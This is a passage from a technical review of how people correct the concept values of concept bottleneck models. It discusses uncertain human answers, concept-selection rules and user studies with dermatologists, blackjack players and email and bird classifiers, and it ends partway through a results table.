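Picking the right concept achieves little if the person then enters the wrong value. Most tests of selection rules avoid this problem because an oracle supplies the true values. In 2023, Collins and colleagues asked people for the values and how sure they were of each one, and put these answers into models that classify birds. The participants didn't choose any concepts, so the results show the effect of their answers alone.

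### What a perfect helper hides

An oracle's answer can only improve a concept's value or leave it right, but a person's answer can also make it worse. Suppose a model is right about bill shape 90% of the time and a person 80% of the time. The oracle's answers would then raise accuracy on that concept by 10 points, and the person's would lower it by 10. If the model were right only half the time, the oracle would add 50 points and the person 30. A simulation with an oracle therefore overstates the benefit wherever people make mistakes, and for some concepts it shows a gain where human answers would cause a loss.

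The robot benchmark of Skirzyński and colleagues shows how wrong answers affect the final label. The table gives the accuracy of a concept bottleneck model with answers from an oracle and from a simulated expert who is right 80% of the time.

| Concepts corrected per robot | Oracle | Simulated expert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Up to one | 91.8% | 88.6% |
| Up to three | 91.8% | 86.6% |
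| All uncertain ones | 92.0% | 86.0% |

The expert's first correction helped most, and the later ones undid more than half of that gain. The first correction probably often went to the knees, where the model did no better than chance. If so, later corrections went to concepts that the model already predicted more accurately than the expert did. In another type of model, which represents each concept as a probability distribution, correcting all uncertain concepts raised accuracy from 86.8% to 90.2% with the oracle but lowered it to 84.3% with the expert. When the person making corrections can be wrong, a rule for choosing concepts also needs to specify when to stop asking.

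*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* found that models which depended more on their concepts gained more from correct edits but lost more from incorrect ones.

### Asking people how sure they are

The annotators who first labelled the bird photographs could mark an answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Collins and colleagues had to convert these words into numbers for a model, and found that the number they chose for "probably" could greatly change accuracy.

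It is also unclear which values the doubt applies to. Someone who says a wing is "probably" blue may be hesitating only between blue and grey. If "probably" means 70%, a narrow reading gives blue 0.7, grey 0.3 and every other colour 0. A broad reading gives blue 0.7 and every other colour 0.3. With ten colours, the broad reading's probabilities add up to 3.4, as if the wing were several colours at once. Accuracy after corrections was substantially lower with the broad reading.

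To avoid this guesswork, Collins and colleagues collected a new dataset, CUB-S. They recruited 89 people through Prolific, and each described two birds using all 28 groups of concepts, which produced 4,984 answers. The researchers' models had consistently misclassified about half of the photographs. For each group, participants selected the values they found plausible and dragged a bar to show how likely each one was. If the tail was out of view, for example, they could spread their answer over several tail shapes.

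People are well calibrated if the concepts they rate at 70% are present about 70% of the time. Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, although their scores were improved by the many zeros they correctly gave to rare values such as "purple". A few were very poorly calibrated. On average, participants set low probabilities too low and high ones too high. Their most common entries were 0 and 100, with another peak at 50, where the bar started.

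These scores rely on the species-wide labels, which Collins and colleagues acknowledge are not definitive, so someone who was reasonably unsure about a hidden wing could be marked wrong. But the labels don't account for all of the disagreement, since people who described the same photograph often differed about wing shape and pattern.

### When "70% sure" and "certain" give different labels

An uncertain answer enters the model the same way as a certain one. The person's probability pᵢ replaces the model's estimate ĉᵢ, and f recomputes the label.

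In the toy model from earlier, "red-winged blackbird" scores 3 × red wing patch + 1 × black body, and "crow" scores 2 × black body. Suppose a photograph shows a blackbird whose folded wing hides most of the red. The model estimates 0.5 for the patch and 0.8 for the body. A person doesn't see a patch and is 70% sure it isn't there.

| Answer about the wing patch | Value entered | Blackbird vs crow score | Predicted label |
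|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 (model's estimate) | 2.3 vs 1.6 | blackbird |
| "70% sure it is absent" | 0.3 | 1.7 vs 1.6 | blackbird |
| "Certain it is absent" | 0 | 0.8 vs 1.6 | crow |

If the interface accepted only yes or no, this person would have to give a definite answer despite reasonable doubt, and the model would predict the wrong species. If the bird really were a crow, the definite answer would be better. Letting people state a probability helps only if they tend to be less sure of the answers they get wrong.

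Entering 0.3 can also give a different result from weighting the two possibilities by their probabilities. With softmax, the toy model gives "blackbird" a probability of 90% if the patch is present and 31% if it is absent. Weighting these by 0.3 and 0.7 gives 49%, which narrowly favours the crow, while entering 0.3 directly gives 52%. A model trained only on zeros and ones may not respond sensibly to a value in between.

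### Accuracy with uncertain answers

Collins and colleagues first tested simulated uncertainty in 2023. They combined ten handwritten digits, each a zero or a one, and had models count the ones, using the digits as concepts. A setting δ controlled how uncertain the simulated person was. The person's answer was a random number between 1 − δ and 1 for a one, and between 0 and δ for a zero. If δ is below 0.5, every answer is on the correct side of 0.5, so the simulated person is uncertain but never wrong.

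When corrections were made in random order, even low levels of uncertainty made them much less effective. The images may account for part of this drop, because the researchers also blended each digit with its opposite to make it as ambiguous as the answer. When the models had concepts for only half of the digits, correcting an ordinary concept bottleneck model lowered its accuracy, and uncertainty lowered it further. Simulated uncertainty also made corrections less effective on chest X-rays.

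Recording an answer as uncertain can help if the alternative is a false "no". About 5% of the annotations in the chest X-ray collection are marked as uncertain. Corrections worked better when the researchers entered these as a value above zero, because the model then received different values for "uncertain" and "absent".

For the birds, the researchers compared a random order of concepts with Skyline, their near-optimal order. Skyline is given the true species and the answer the person would give about every remaining concept. It tries each answer in the model and uses the one that most raises the probability of the true species, so it may choose a wrong answer that happens to raise that probability.

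With the CUB-S answers, accuracy under Skyline rose quickly and then fell, because Skyline left the harmful answers until last. It often left the colour of the upperparts until near the end, for example, and participants' answers on that concept varied a lot. Random order reaches the harmful answers sooner. Both methods end at the same reduced accuracy once the person has answered every question, so Skyline's advantage comes from using the good answers first.

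Training with uncertain concept values made the models more robust, even when the uncertainty differed between training and testing. Moderate uncertainty worked best, and too much did harm. Training on the original annotators' confidence ratings, combined across each species, also reduced but did not eliminate the losses on CUB-S. Participants could spread their doubt unevenly over many values, which the three original ratings don't capture.

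### Rules that consider the person

The standard selection rules can pick a concept that would determine the label but that the person can't judge, such as the wing shape of a bird with closed wings.

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, added the person to the score:

score = k₁ × model's uncertainty + k₂ × concept's importance + k₃ × person's confidence

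They measure the model's uncertainty by running the model several times with random parts switched off and taking the entropy of its average estimate. They calculate a concept's importance by multiplying its value by the sum of its absolute weights. For the person's confidence, they used the original bird annotators' visibility ratings, from 1 ("not visible") to 4 ("definitely visible"). In their 2023 test on birds, including confidence led to better corrections than using only uncertainty and importance.

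Because the rule adds the three terms, a high score on two of them can outweigh a complete lack of confidence. The table shows this with invented numbers and equal weights.

| | Uncertainty | Importance | Confidence | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing shape (wings closed) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Bill shape | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.14 |

The sum selects the wing shape, which the person can't see. Multiplying the terms would select the bill instead, and so would a larger k₃. But someone has to choose the weights, and Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou consider it unrealistic to have validation data for tuning a selection rule.

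The rule also depends on knowing the person's confidence before asking the question. The experiment used ratings that the bird annotators gave while labelling the same photographs, but a system with a new user would have to predict them. The CUB-S participants tended to set high probabilities too high, so a rule based on stated confidence would sometimes select a concept about which the person is confident but wrong.

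Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a model on examples of a person's answers so that it can learn where that person is reliable. For each concept, the model can give a value or hand the question over. A wrong value costs 1, and handing over costs λ plus another 1 if the person is wrong. The model should therefore hand over a concept when

probability that the person is wrong + λ < probability that the model is wrong

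If the model is wrong 30% of the time and the person 20%, handing over to the person is worthwhile at λ = 0.05 (0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, below 0.30) but not at λ = 0.15 (0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35, above 0.30). The comparison doesn't include how much the concept affects the label, so the person may have to answer a question that makes no difference to the species.

Handing over concepts to a simulated person helped on synthetic data when that person was always right. For the bird data, Pugnana and colleagues simulated fallible answers from the original annotators' confidence ratings. Concept accuracy levelled off at about 95%, and handing over concepts did not noticeably improve the species predictions. In one example, however, the model handed over five concepts for a sparrow, including some for body parts that were partly or almost entirely hidden. The answers corrected the model's label even though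 some of them were wrong.

### Mistakes in the training labels

Human errors also affect a model before anyone corrects it, because people label its training data. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lists ordinary mistakes, subjective disagreements and differences in expertise as sources of wrong labels. In its tests on birds, raising annotation noise to 40% reduced task accuracy from 74.3% to 4.0%. The paper proposes, among other remedies, correcting the concepts the model is most uncertain about.

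*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) trains models with a method designed to tolerate wrong labels, then corrects concepts in the same order. On the bird data, these models responded better to corrections than a model built to represent uncertainty explicitly. Better estimates of a model's uncertainty help a rule find the model's errors, but they don't show whether the next person to answer will be right.

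A person who can't supply the right value may still notice that the model's value is doubtful. *ReCBM* (2026) simulates this with a model that uses an uncertainty rating for each concept to refine its concept values. The researchers reversed some of the model's concept predictions, which produced confident errors and uncertain correct values. A simulated helper then marked the errors as uncertain and the correct values as certain, without changing the values themselves. The more ratings it corrected, the more accurate the concepts and final labels became.

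The helper knew exactly which values were wrong, and the researchers had created errors for which the ratings were as misleading as possible, so real users would probably achieve less. A study with people would need to measure how often they spot a wrong value without knowing the right one.

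## Doctors and card players correct a model's concepts

The crowdworkers who picked bird concepts were not the people who entered values, but anyone who uses a concept model at work has to do both. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) studied this with doctors diagnosing skin conditions and volunteers playing blackjack. Earlier tests, such as those of Koh and colleagues, had used an oracle to make the corrections.

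People's edits mostly made the concept values more accurate. The accuracy of the models' labels usually stayed about the same or fell, and it rose only for a blackjack model that misread some of the cards.

### Twelve doctors and ten photographs

The skin study had 12 participants, all doctors, consultants or trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each saw the same ten photographs in random order. Five showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and five showed seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth.

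The screen showed each photograph next to the model's diagnosis and its estimates for 22 concepts, such as "plaque", "scale" and "brown". Each concept had a slider from 0 to 1, and moving it immediately updated the diagnosis. Half of the doctors also saw saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that counted for or against a concept. The doctors then gave their own diagnosis and said whether the model had influenced it.

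The model diagnosed 88.5% of its test photographs correctly, but only seven of these ten. Correcting a concept could therefore fix a wrong diagnosis on at most three of them.

Furby's doctoral thesis, *Interpreting Concept Models For Effective Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), describes both studies in more detail. The model had learned to tell "malignant" from "benign", but a dermatologist advised the team that diagnosing a condition would be closer to a doctor's normal work, so the researchers displayed "malignant" as "malignant melanoma" and "benign" as "seborrhoeic keratosis".

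Every doctor had the model and the sliders. Without a group that worked unaided, the study can't show whether either of them helped.

### Blackjack with two models

In blackjack, a player tries to get closer to a total of 21 than the dealer without going over. The 104 volunteers were mostly university students and staff. At each move, they could take another card, stop, or surrender for half the usual loss. Each played one game alone and then 14 with a model that suggested moves. A move counted as right if it matched a published strategy guide, so luck with the cards did not affect the score.

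The concepts were the player's total, whether the player had an ace worth 11, the dealer's first card, and whether the dealer had several cards. One model predicted the right move 98.9% of the time in testing. The other was trained on pictures in which the aces and sevens came from a differently designed deck, so it often misread those cards in the standard deck. It predicted the right move 81.3% of the time.

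Each model had four groups of 13 people. The first group saw only the suggested move, and the second also saw three concepts. The third saw all the concepts and could change them with sliders, and the fourth also had saliency maps.

Suppose a player holds a ten and a seven, but the model reads the total as 14 and suggests taking another card. The player can see that the total is 17, and the usual advice at 17 is to stop. Because the sliders run only from 0 to 1, each total is presumably a separate concept, so the player has to turn "14" off and "17" on. Between these two edits, the model receives either two totals or none, which is impossible in a real hand. Its suggestion at that point is weak evidence of whether the player chose the right concepts.

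### Corrections and experiments

Furby and colleagues tried to separate edits that correct an error from edits that explore how the model responds. They counted an edit as an error correction if the person changed the concept only once for that photograph or move and set it to at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. They called all other edits "feature adjustments", which the table lists as exploration.

| | Edits | Error correction | Exploration | Changed the model's label |
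|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, sliders | 82 | 48 | 34 | 12 |
| Skin, sliders and saliency maps | 11 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| Blackjack, accurate model | 84 | 11 | 73 | 13 |
| Blackjack, less accurate model | 159 | 72 | 87 | 16 |

In the skin study, seven of the 12 doctors made all 93 edits, and two of those seven together made almost 60. In blackjack, 23 of the 52 people with sliders made 243 edits. The 52 people played 728 games with the model, but the edits affected only 60 moves.

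Players seem to have noticed the model's mistakes. Error corrections made up 45% of the edits to the less accurate model and 13% of those to the accurate one. Players kept making about two edits per move throughout the study when the model had misread the cards, but edited less and less when it had read them correctly. Bogani and colleagues (2026) also found that participants intervened far more often when the model's concepts were wrong.

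However, whether an edit counts as an error correction depends on how the person moved the slider, regardless of whether the model's value was wrong. Setting a correct value to zero out of curiosity counts as correcting an error, and setting a missed concept to 0.85 counts as exploring. About half of the doctors' edits were error corrections by this definition, but that doesn't show how often the doctors were right.

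Furby and colleagues suggest that doctors with saliency maps made fewer edits because they had already learned enough about the model from the maps. But these doctors made only 11 edits in total, so the two most active editors must both have been in the group without maps. Without those two, that group would have made only about 20 edits.

### Better concept values, but rarely better labels

The studies report concept accuracy as precision and recall. Precision is the share of concepts marked as present that really are present, and recall is the share of present concepts that are marked as present.

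Edits improved the less accurate blackjack model most. In his thesis, Furby reports that players raised its precision by 15 to 20%, and its recall also rose. In the skin study, edits raised precision in the group without maps, while recall stayed level or rose in both groups. Edits to the accurate blackjack model lowered its precision. Its recall also fell, but recovered when players made four or more edits.

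Label accuracy followed a different pattern. For the less accurate blackjack model, it stayed level or improved with up to four edits. The skin model's diagnoses were about as accurate after one to three edits as before. The accurate blackjack model fell from 100% to between 90% and 100% after one to three edits, and fell further after more.

The results for larger numbers of edits mean little. In one group with the less accurate model, accuracy fell to 0% after four edits, but players in that group made four or more edits on only one move.

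The accurate model's starting value of 100% matters more. The model had already suggested the right move every time a player edited its concepts, so the edits could only lower its accuracy or leave it unchanged. This comparison therefore can't show whether players chose concepts well.

### How accurate the people were

The seven doctors who edited concepts got 55 of 70 diagnoses right (78.6%), and the five who didn't got 39 of 50 right (78.0%; p = 0.46). With one more correct diagnosis, the five would have had the higher accuracy.

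Doctors with saliency maps were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% without them. The difference was only four diagnoses out of 60 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Overall, the doctors mistook 7 of 60 melanomas for harmless growths and 19 of 60 harmless growths for melanomas. Missing a melanoma is much more dangerous, but overall accuracy counts both mistakes equally.

The blackjack results depend on the model and on what the players saw:

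| What players had | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Suggested move and three concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Sliders, but never used them | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Sliders, and used them | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Sliders and maps, but never used the sliders | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Sliders and maps, and used the sliders | 83.4% | 86.6% |

Players were right 74.4% of the time in the game without a model. This game always came first, so practice may explain part of the later improvement.

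Some of the published summary figures can't be right. The averages for the accurate and less accurate models repeat the figures for the groups that saw only the suggested move, but the full results imply averages of about 86% and 81%. The paper also gives 83.3% for all players who made edits, although all four subgroups of these players scored higher. This figure was probably swapped with the 84.7% given for everyone else. If so, players who edited were slightly more accurate, which fits the "trend of higher accuracy" that Furby and colleagues mention, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.27).

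Another inconsistency is in Furby's thesis, where a breakdown by blackjack skill gives an accuracy of at least 89.2% at every skill level with the accurate model. Those figures can't average 86%, so either the two tables report different measures of accuracy or one of them is wrong.

Players did better when they saw the concepts than when they saw only the suggested move (p = 0.042), but using the sliders had no clear effect on accuracy. The evidence that seeing concepts helps is weak because the significant results in both studies come from one-tailed tests, which check for a difference in only one direction. Their p-values are between 0.03 and 0.042, and two-tailed tests would roughly double these, putting them all above the usual threshold of 0.05.

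### Agreement and over-trust

Furby and colleagues measure trust by how often a person's answer agrees with the model's label. They call it over-trust when people agree with the model more often than it is right, or when agreement rises but accuracy doesn't. An edit can change the model's label, so they report agreement with its first label, its last label, and any label it gave along the way.

| | First label | Last label | Any label |
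|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, 32 diagnoses with edits | 65.6% | 65.6% | 78.1% |
| Skin, 88 diagnoses without edits | 81.8% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| Blackjack, 60 moves with edits | 76.7% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| Blackjack, moves without edits | 77.1% | 77.1% | 77.1% |

In the skin study, doctors agreed with the model 81.8% of the time when they made no edits, although it was right on only 70% of the photographs. Furby and colleagues conclude that the doctors over-trusted the model in this condition. They think editing brought trust in the model closer to the level its accuracy justified, and report a p-value of 0.03 for the difference in agreement.

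A simple test on the counts gives a p-value of about 0.03 for agreement with the first label, but about 0.3 for agreement with any label. The significant difference therefore seems to concern the model's diagnosis before any edits, which editing can't have changed. More likely, doctors edited concepts because they disagreed with the model.

Doctors who agree with the model at the right rate may also be trusting it on the wrong photographs. A doctor could agree with it on seven of the ten, including all three that it got wrong. People can also agree with a model without trusting it. Most doctors said at the beginning that the model had not influenced them, and one commented that they "didn't use the concepts at all". Asking for a diagnosis before showing the model's answer would have revealed how often the model changed a doctor's mind.

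For blackjack, Furby and colleagues report that interventions significantly increased agreement, from 77.1% to 86.7% (p = 0.041). This counts a match with any suggestion the model made, so each edit that changed the suggestion gave the player another chance to match. The difference is smaller for agreement with the last suggestion, and a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.13. The skin study had only two diagnoses, so a single change of label guaranteed a match. Players may also have adjusted the sliders until the model suggested the move they already wanted, which would raise agreement without changing their decision.

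The paper also misreports the models' task accuracies when comparing them with how often players agreed with each model. The figures it gives, 99.8% and 96.4%, are concept accuracies. The less accurate model suggested the wrong move almost one time in five, so players had much better reason to disagree with it than the paper implies.

Little data supports the claim that editing led to over-trust in the accurate model. Players edited its concepts on 20 moves, and its first suggestion was right every time. Harmful over-trust would mean that a player changed the concepts, got a worse suggestion and followed it. According to the published percentages, this happened on at most two moves, and on those the players may have preferred the worse move from the start.

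### Did people and models rely on different concepts?

According to Furby and colleagues, better concept values rarely improved the labels because people edited concepts that had little influence on the model's output. They cite the bird study, in which crowdworkers' selections worked poorly for the model, and note that only 12 of the 82 edits by doctors who had no saliency maps changed the diagnosis.

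That count is weak evidence. The model was already right on most of the photographs, where a good correction should leave the diagnosis unchanged. Only half of the 82 edits switched a concept between absent and present. The doctors also made about three edits per diagnosis, so the 12 changes occurred within 27 diagnoses.

Stronger evidence suggests that the doctors and the skin model relied on different concepts. *SkinCon* (2023), which introduced the concept labels for these photographs, tested another model with the same 22 concepts. That model was more likely to predict a malignancy if a photograph showed an ulcer, black colouring or telangiectasia (visible small blood vessels). Telangiectasia is most typical of basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer other than melanoma. If the model in the doctors' study had learned a similar link, it would have treated small blood vessels as a sign of what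 the screen called melanoma. Doctors also commonly look for asymmetry and an irregular border when they suspect melanoma, but there was no slider for either.

The explanation fits blackjack less well. The concepts contain the information that the strategy guide uses, and competent players would need to know their total and the dealer's card even if they followed a different strategy. When the less accurate model misread the cards, players' edits improved its suggestions, so they must have changed concepts that affected them.

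Furby and colleagues report only the number of edits people made. They could test their explanation directly by listing the concepts people edited and measuring how much each one affects the model's label.

Small samples are a simpler explanation for the skin results. The model was wrong on only three photographs, so corrections could fix at most three diagnoses. Two doctors made most of the edits, and their habits may not be typical. A study this small could easily miss a useful improvement or a harmful effect.

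Self-selection affects the comparisons between people who edited and people who didn't. With the less accurate blackjack model and no saliency maps, players who used the sliders were 8.6 percentage points more accurate than those who didn't, but more careful or skilled players may have been more willing to try the sliders. The slider users edited concepts on 21 moves and still chose the model's first suggestion on 14 of them, so editing could have led them to reject it on at most seven moves.

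Comparing whole groups avoids this problem, because players did not choose whether they got sliders. With the accurate model, players who saw three concepts were right 91.0% of the time, while the groups with sliders averaged around 85%. The sliders may have distracted people, but these groups also saw the full list of concepts instead of three, so the longer list could explain the difference. Self-selection can't explain why the accurate model's suggestions got worse, since that result comes from comparing the same moves before and after the edits.

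Exploration explains the blackjack results best. With the accurate model, 87% of the edits were exploratory, and both the concept values and the suggestions became less accurate, as expected when people change correct values to see how the model responds. Players made far more corrections with the less accurate model, and both the values and the suggestions improved. Exploration explains less of the skin results, because the doctors' edits left the concept values at least as accurate overall as before. The small number of wrong diagnoses and the poorly matched concepts are more likely reasons for those results.

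An interface could have one button to try a value and another to confirm it, so that researchers could score only the confirmed edits and leave out exploration. To test whether people choose the right concepts, researchers could set the concepts each person changed to their true values, do the same for an equal number of concepts chosen at random or by a selection rule, and compare the results. Neither study did this, so the results show that people can often improve a model's concept values, but not whether they choose better concepts than chance or an algorithm would.

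## An experiment on concept models as decision support

Every doctor in the skin study had sliders, so the results couldn't show whether the sliders helped. In 2026, Bogani and colleagues at the University of Trento ran a much larger experiment with comparison groups, in which 705 people classified emails or birds. People who saw a model's concepts were more accurate than those who worked unaided, but being able to edit the concepts did not clearly improve accuracy further. Participants still changed wrong concepts far more often than right ones.

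### Two tasks and four levels of help

In the first task, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people decided whether photographs showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Each person classified ten items. The researchers expected participants to be familiar with emails but to find the concepts describing them open to interpretation. They expected the birds to be unfamiliar but the concepts describing them to be clear.

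Each model had six concepts, three supporting each answer. "Time pressure", for example, counted towards a fraudulent email and "reply request" towards a legitimate one. "Plain sides" counted towards Le Conte's sparrow and "striped chest" towards the Savannah sparrow. The instructions defined each concept and named the answer it supported.

The first group worked without help, and the second saw the model's label. The third saw the label and six boxes, blue for each concept the model had detected and grey for the others. The fourth could also click a box to switch the concept on or off and see whether the label changed. Each group had 85 to 95 people.

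The model labelled eight of each person's ten items correctly. Besides accuracy, the researchers measured participants' confidence, their edits and their trust in the model.

The researchers removed senders' addresses from the emails so that participants couldn't rely on a clue that the model lacked. This made the comparison between groups cleaner, but it also removed information that people would normally check.

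Before recruiting, Bogani and colleagues used simulations to estimate that they needed 340 people per task. They didn't look at any results until they had recruited everyone. They don't mention preregistering their analyses, so readers can't check which comparisons they chose in advance.

### Editing added little to seeing

The table gives each group's accuracy and its odds ratio relative to the unaided group, with the 95% interval in brackets. The odds of a correct answer are its probability divided by the probability of a wrong one, so 75% accuracy means odds of 3. An odds ratio of 2 would double those odds to 6, or 86% accuracy.

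| Help | Emails: accuracy | Emails: odds ratio | Birds: accuracy | Birds: odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | – | 73% | – |
| Label | 81% | 1.44 (1.11 to 1.89) | 79% | 1.42 (0.95 to 2.11) |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 1.75 (1.33 to 2.31) | 82% | 1.85 (1.24 to 2.76) |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 1.65 (1.25 to 2.18) | 83% | 1.98 (1.32 to 2.96) |

Both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the unaided group in both tasks. They also scored slightly higher than the 80% they could have reached by copying the model. But neither group did significantly better than people who saw only the label, so the label may account for most of the gain.

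Comparing the last two rows shows the added effect of editing. The published standard errors imply an odds ratio of 0.94 for emails (0.70 to 1.27) and 1.07 for birds (0.70 to 1.63). These intervals make a large benefit unlikely, but they are consistent with a benefit of roughly three percentage points on emails and six on birds.

Bogani and colleagues excluded 209 of the 551 people they recruited for the bird task, 196 of them for failing attention checks. Of those 196, 130 were in the unaided group and only 9 were in the editing group. The people left in the unaided group were probably unusually attentive, so the table probably understates how much the model helped. The comparison between editing and only seeing the concepts is safer, because the group that only saw them lost just 19 people to failed checks.

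### A third of the group never edited

Of the people who could edit concepts, 31 of 87 in the email task (36%) and 30 of 86 in the bird task (35%) never changed one. Many of the doctors and card players in the earlier studies hadn't used their sliders either.

Excluding these 30 people raises the editing group's accuracy on birds from 83% to 86%, significantly better than the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049). Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models help most when people actively use them.

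This comparison is no longer fair, because it removes the less active people from only one group. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining people may have been more motivated. They doubt that this explains the whole result, because the same exclusion produced no comparable improvement for emails. But the editing group's odds ratio compared with unaided people rose for both tasks, from 1.65 to 2.04 for emails and from 1.98 to 2.69 for birds. Even after the exclusion, the people who edited bird concepts were not significantly more accurate than the group that could only look at them (p = 0.71).

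A better test would randomly require some participants to review every concept before answering. Researchers could then compare whole groups without removing anyone.

### When the model was right and when it was wrong

The table shows accuracy on the birds, split by whether the model's label was right. Bogani and colleagues report the first column and the 60% figure. The other three figures follow from the overall accuracies and could be off by four or five points because of rounding.

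| Help | Model's label right | Model's label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | about 69% |
| Label | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and concepts | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and editable concepts | 89% | 60% |

Participants chose between only two species, so anyone who misclassified a bird that the model also got wrong had given the model's answer. In the editing group, this happened 40% of the time. The unaided group, which saw no label from the model, also got about 31% of these photographs wrong, so over-reliance can't explain all of the editing group's errors.

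The model's help therefore raised accuracy when its label was right and seems to have lowered it when the label was wrong. Only the gains are statistically clear, partly because each person saw just two wrongly labelled birds, drawn from a pool of four. The gains counted for more overall because the model was right on eight items out of ten. With a less accurate model, the same behaviour would help less and could do harm.

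In the email task, all three kinds of help again raised accuracy when the label was right. When the label was wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label (p = 0.047). This is the experiment's best evidence that concepts help people reject a bad label, but it is weak because the bird task showed no such advantage and people who could edit the email concepts did not do significantly better than the label-only group.

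Wrong concepts might also lead people to reject a correct label. In an exploratory analysis of the birds, people who could only look at the concepts seemed less likely to accept a correct label with each additional concept error (odds ratio 0.72, 0.32 to 1.59). People who could edit the concepts showed no such tendency, and the difference between the groups was just significant (p = 0.042). Someone who can fix an obviously wrong concept and see that the label stays the same may have less reason to distrust the label. This is a hypothesis to test in another experiment, because the interval is so wide.

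### Which concepts people changed

The result most relevant to selection is that, for the emails, the odds that people edited a concept were about five times higher when the model's detection of it was wrong. The published odds ratio, for correct versus wrong detection, is 0.19 (0.14 to 0.28).

| | Emails: detection wrong | Emails: detection correct | Birds: detection wrong | Birds: detection correct |
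|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed share edited | 22% | 9% | 33% | 5% |
| Statistical model's estimate | 12% | 3% | 15% | 1% |

The second row converts the statistical model's odds into probabilities. For emails with wrong detection, the odds of an edit are 0.14, so the probability is 0.14 / 1.14, or 12%. Multiplying these odds by the odds ratio of 0.19 gives odds of 0.027 for emails with correct detection, or a probability of about 3%. The estimates are lower than the observed shares because they describe a typical participant, while a few very active editors raise the average. For the birds, the odds ratio is 0.06 (0.04 to 0.07), so the odds of an edit were about 17 times as high when detection was wrong.

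Bogani and colleagues describe the unit of this analysis in two ways. Their methods section refers to individual concepts, but their results captions refer to intervening at least once in a trial, which is one email or photograph. A concept-level result would show that people identified which concept was wrong, rather than only noticing that something was wrong, which is all a trial-level result would show.

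The edit counts support the concept-level reading. Participants made an average of 9.62 edits across ten photographs, or 16 for every 100 concepts shown, which lies between the observed 5% and 33%. The trial-level reading fits badly because shares of 5% and 33% can't average to the roughly 40% of trials in which people must have edited something. That estimate follows from accuracy of 88% on trials with an edit, 79% on trials without one and 83% overall.

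If each counted edit changed one concept, the averages imply that only about a third of email edits changed a value that disagreed with the annotation, compared with about four-fifths of bird edits. The email share can be this low despite a high odds ratio because the model got most email concepts right, so even a low rate of edits to those concepts produces many edits.

Some of the email edits that look mistaken may have been reasonable, because they were judged against annotations on which careful readers often disagree. Language models had produced these annotations from examples by experts. When two of the researchers annotated the experiment's emails themselves, they agreed on only 74% of the concept values, compared with 90% for the birds.

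### Finding an error and repairing the label

Pugnana and colleagues object that tests of concept models usually assume people can tell when a correction is needed and always make it correctly. Bogani and colleagues found that people often noticed wrong concepts, which supports a weaker version of the first assumption, but left most of them unchanged.

Correcting a wrong concept does not always fix the label. In the first blackbird example, correcting the black body was accurate but left the label wrong. If the sparrow model missed both the striped chest and the white throat, clicking either one would count as editing a wrong concept, even if only one click changed the label. The participants knew which species each concept supported but not how much weight it had, so they had no direct way to tell which click would fix the label except by trying them.

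The instructions asked participants who agreed with the label but not with the concepts to correct the concepts anyway. Many edits may therefore have been attempts to describe the bird accurately rather than to repair the label by choosing the most useful concept.

Accuracy on edited trials is the experiment's closest measure of repair. On birds, people were right 88% of the time when they edited and 79% when they didn't (odds ratio 2.78, 1.73 to 4.46). On emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. But people chose when to edit, and they may have edited on photographs they found easy to judge or were examining closely. The figures also measure the person's accuracy, not the model's, and a person could answer correctly even if the edits left the model's label wrong.

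Bogani and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to the birds being less familiar and their concepts clearer. It may also be that correcting concepts could improve the bird model much more, on average, than the email model. Setting every concept to its annotated value raises the bird model's accuracy on test photographs from 81.4% to 100%, but raises the email model's accuracy only from 92.3% to about 93%.

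The bird model's 100% score overstates how useful the concepts are. The researchers chose six concepts whose species-wide labels differ between the two sparrows, so any one of them reveals the species. Photographs of individual birds don't always match those labels, and some of the names on the screen differed from what the model had learned. The detector shown as "crested head" was trained on labels for a brown crown, and the one shown as "warm-coloured eyebrow" was trained on labels for nape colour. If a Savannah sparrow's crown feathers lie flat, someone who accurately switches off "crested head" pushes the model towards the wrong species.

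The experiment therefore provides good evidence that people can find wrong concepts when these are few and visible, but doesn't show that they choose the ones that correct the label. It had no group in which a selection rule or a random draw chose the edits. The researchers published their data and code, so others could check how often participants' clicks turned a wrong label into a right one. They could then compare this with the same number of simulated clicks on random concepts, or on the concepts the model predicted with the least confidence.

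### Choosing where a model looks

In an earlier experiment, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) also found that editing added little. People edited parts of a photograph instead of named concepts (*Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always...*).

The bird classifier retrieves the 50 most similar training photographs, divides the new photograph into a 7 × 7 grid and looks for matching patches. Participants saw its label, with matching patches marked on five example photographs, and had to accept or reject the label. Some could also choose which patches the classifier should use and see the resulting label. They did this about twice per photograph.

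Eighteen people, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions. They were right 72.7% of the time with fixed explanations and 73.6% with editable ones (p = 0.749). The published averages and standard deviations imply an interval for the effect of editable explanations on accuracy, from about 5 percentage points worse to 6 points better. The true uncertainty is greater because that calculation treats 70 batches of decisions as independent, although only 18 people made them.

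People in both conditions were much better at accepting right labels than at rejecting wrong ones:

| | Fixed explanation | Editable explanation |
|---|---|---|
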